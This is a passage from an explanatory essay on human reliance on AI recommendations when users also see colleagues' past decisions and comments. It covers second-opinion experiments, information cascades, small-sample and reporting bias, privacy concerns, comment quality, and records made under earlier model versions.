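The peers were also worse at the task than the AI. Their rates of agreement with it imply that those who agreed most often were right about 72% of the time, and those who agreed least only about 42%, worse than tossing a coin. A peer's disagreement made people less willing to follow the AI, even when the AI was right.

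In a second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told participants that some of the same second opinions came from another AI. This made no detectable difference to how much people relied on the first AI. People seem to have responded to the disagreement itself rather than to social pressure from another person. But the stated source can matter in other ways. In *Guidance Source Matters*, Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025) gave people equally good suggestions for a data analysis, supposedly from an AI, an expert or a group of analysts in their organisation. People used and checked the suggestions differently depending on the stated source, and those who thought the suggestions came from an AI reported both more benefit and more regret.

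A third experiment by Lu, Wang and Yin, with 336 people, offered second opinions only on request. Only 34% of participants in one group and 39% in the other asked for one. Those who asked and whose peers usually agreed with the AI accepted 47% of its wrong answers, while similar people without the option accepted 61%. They did not reject significantly more of its right answers. This result is encouraging, but it is based on 31 people who had chosen to ask. The researchers suggest including the reasons behind a second opinion, as the comments in colleagues' records do, but they did not test this.

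### How ten records can hold the evidence of two

People can copy one another's mistakes without any pressure to conform. Suppose users decide one after another whether to accept or reject the same recommendation. Each user sees what earlier users chose, but not why, and has a private judgement that is right 70% of the time. The second user goes with her own judgement if she disagrees with the first user's choice.

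If each user's own judgement is wrong 30% of the time, the first two users are both wrong in 9% of runs (0.3 × 0.3). The third user then sees two matching choices. Even if her own judgement is right, it is rational for her to copy them, because they reflect two judgements that are each as reliable as hers. Later users can't tell from her choice what she privately thought, so the fourth and fifth are in the same position as she was. Economists call this an information cascade. In 49% of runs, the first two users are both right and the others copy a correct choice. In the remaining 42%, the first two disagree, their choices cancel out, and the next two users start afresh. Over time, about 16% of runs settle on the wrong choice.

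A reader who doesn't know about the copying will overestimate how much evidence the records provide. The table assumes that accepting and rejecting were equally likely to be right at the start.

| Matching records | Chance they are right if everyone judged independently | Chance they are right if everyone after the second copied |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 93% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 84% |
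| 10 | 99.98% | 84% |

An AI recommendation can make records of other people's choices more misleading, because every user sees the same recommendation. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this effect among users who decide one after another. If the AI is at least as accurate as each user's own judgement, and users know this, even the first user follows it. Ten acceptances then reflect a single AI prediction and no human evidence, but a reader may count that prediction ten times. If the AI is less accurate than the users, the early ones still act on their own judgement. When users are right 70% of the time, the group then corrects 62% of the AI's errors but also overturns 11% of its right answers.

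Real people copy less readily than the model predicts. Lu and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment with 480 sequences in which 11 people in turn judged whether a news story was true. The AI was right 75% of the time and people's first impressions were barely better than chance, so they would have done best to follow the AI every time. But when they saw the AI's prediction after forming an impression, they gave it only about half as much weight as that impression, and about as much as three or four earlier users' judgements. By these estimates, it would take about seven matching judgements from others to outweigh a person's own impression. However, about 20% of participants were in a group that gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression. When such a person accepts a wrong prediction early on, later users may mistake that person's answer for an independent human judgement.

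In simulations, Lu and colleagues gave each user a prediction from a different AI. This raised the group's accuracy from 85% to 99% when the AIs were right 85% of the time and the group mixed cautious and trusting users. The researchers assumed that the AIs make their mistakes independently, but models that learned from the same sales records will often make the same ones. A company would also have to pay for several systems.

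It would take less effort to have users record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation or their colleagues' records, although this adds time to every decision. Comments also help against cascades, because they can pass on the evidence behind a choice. A comment such as "The client told me its budget is frozen" gives the next seller something to weigh. If the comment is "went with the others", she can tell that the record adds no new evidence. However, someone who copied may make up a better-sounding reason afterwards.

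### What three records can show

A small number of records can mislead even if the records are independent. If one of three colleagues made a sale at the recommended price, the observed success rate is 33%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. With ten sales in 30 records, the range is still about 17% to 53%.

More records won't help if users mainly write about failures. Suppose a tool gets 80 of 100 prices right, and sellers comment on half of its 20 mistakes but only a tenth of its successes. A reader will see 10 comments about mistakes and 8 about successes, and may conclude that the tool is usually wrong. The company can avoid this by logging every result automatically and showing the overall success rate next to the comments. But it needs a reliable way to find out which prices were right, and a prominent success rate may itself prompt people to follow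 the tool without thinking.

### Privacy and surveillance

A record that helps a colleague can also help a manager find out who made a mistake. Some of the people Ehsan and colleagues interviewed did not want others in the organisation to see their past performance, and some feared employers would force them to share it. One asked about her own information, "Who will see it? What can they do with it?" A participant who worked with health professionals said some of them would not want everybody at their practice to have access to outcomes.

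Surveillance can also distort the records. If a seller expects trouble for overruling the tool but not for following it, she may follow it against her better judgement. Her colleagues will then take her acceptance as a sign that the price was good.

Participants suggested replacing names with general details, such as a person's position, or combining the records into totals. Removing names and photos would also reduce the risk that readers favour a friend or judge a comment by its author's appearance. But names show readers whose expertise they are relying on and whom they can call for more detail. Job titles still give some idea of expertise, though in a small team a title and a date could identify the author. Totals protect people's identities better, but they leave out the reasons and still show what most people chose, which is the information most likely to encourage herding.

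Another participant wanted each team to decide how much the rest of the organisation could see. This respects differences between professions, but a seller may never see a warning she needs because another team kept it private. None of these arrangements prevents misuse by managers with access to the full records, so a company would also need rules about who can use them in performance reviews. Such rules make it harder to investigate someone who is careless.

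### Too many comments, too few good ones

The mock-up showed three comments, but a busy tool can collect hundreds within a week. Participants worried about finding the relevant ones, especially in hospitals, where doctors have little time. They suggested summaries, statistics and showing records only when someone needs them. Ehsan and colleagues also suggest filters and letting users define which past cases count as similar.

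A summary of the records may mention that most clients found the price too high but omit the one comment about this client's budget. Statistics show how many people made a choice but not why. Filters let a seller look for records that support the price she already wanted to charge. Showing records only on request saves time, but in the film review experiment, about two thirds of the people who could request second opinions never did. The people who most need a warning may also not know they need one.

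Many comments will also be of little use. As one participant said, "not all whys are created equal". From the note "price too high", the next seller can't tell whether the problem was the client, the season or the tool. Some participants wanted the company to check comments for quality and for confidential information that could lead to a lawsuit. This requires a reviewer, and a warning about a frozen budget may arrive too late if it waits a week for approval. A form with set questions produces more consistent answers without a reviewer, but it may have no place for the fact that made a case unusual.

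When colleagues can't or won't explain their decisions, Ehsan et al. suggest linking those decisions to relevant guidelines or documents. These sources can show a reader what the company's rules were, but usually not why a colleague departed from them.

Good comments are scarce partly because the people who write them rarely benefit from them. A participant with experience in oncology said it was very hard to get doctors to give a system feedback, since they were short of time and saw it as unpaid work. A seller who handles 100 quotes a month and spends two minutes commenting on each would spend more than three hours a month writing for others.

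Ehsan and colleagues recommend making it easier to contribute and making the benefits of contributing more visible. A company could ask for a single sentence, which would save time but lose detail. Or it could ask for comments only on recommendations that the seller rejected, but the records would then fill with rejections, and readers may think the tool is worse than it is. Paying for comments would produce more of them, but people might write whatever earned the payment. Crediting authors by name would bring back the privacy problem.

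### Records made under an earlier version

Developers update AI systems, and some systems adapt as people use them, so a colleague may have been responding to a tool that behaved differently from the current one. Suppose she wrote last year that the tool doesn't account for frozen budgets, and the developers have since added budget data. A seller who still follows her advice will lower a price that the tool has already lowered. The seller can't tell from the date of her comment that it is outdated without also knowing when the tool changed.

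Ehsan and colleagues propose that when a system shows older records, it should flag how the AI has changed since then. To do this, a company has to store which version made each recommendation and explain each change in terms users understand. That may be impossible if the company rents its model from a vendor who changes it without notice. Hiding all records from earlier versions would be simpler, but users would have none to look at right after an update.

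A better rule would depend on what the comment is about. An update can make a comment about the tool's errors obsolete, but it doesn't affect a comment that the client values a long relationship with the company. To apply the rule, the company would have to separate comments about the tool from comments about the client, and many are about both. If a colleague wrote only "too expensive for them", nobody can tell from the record whether an update has since fixed the problem.
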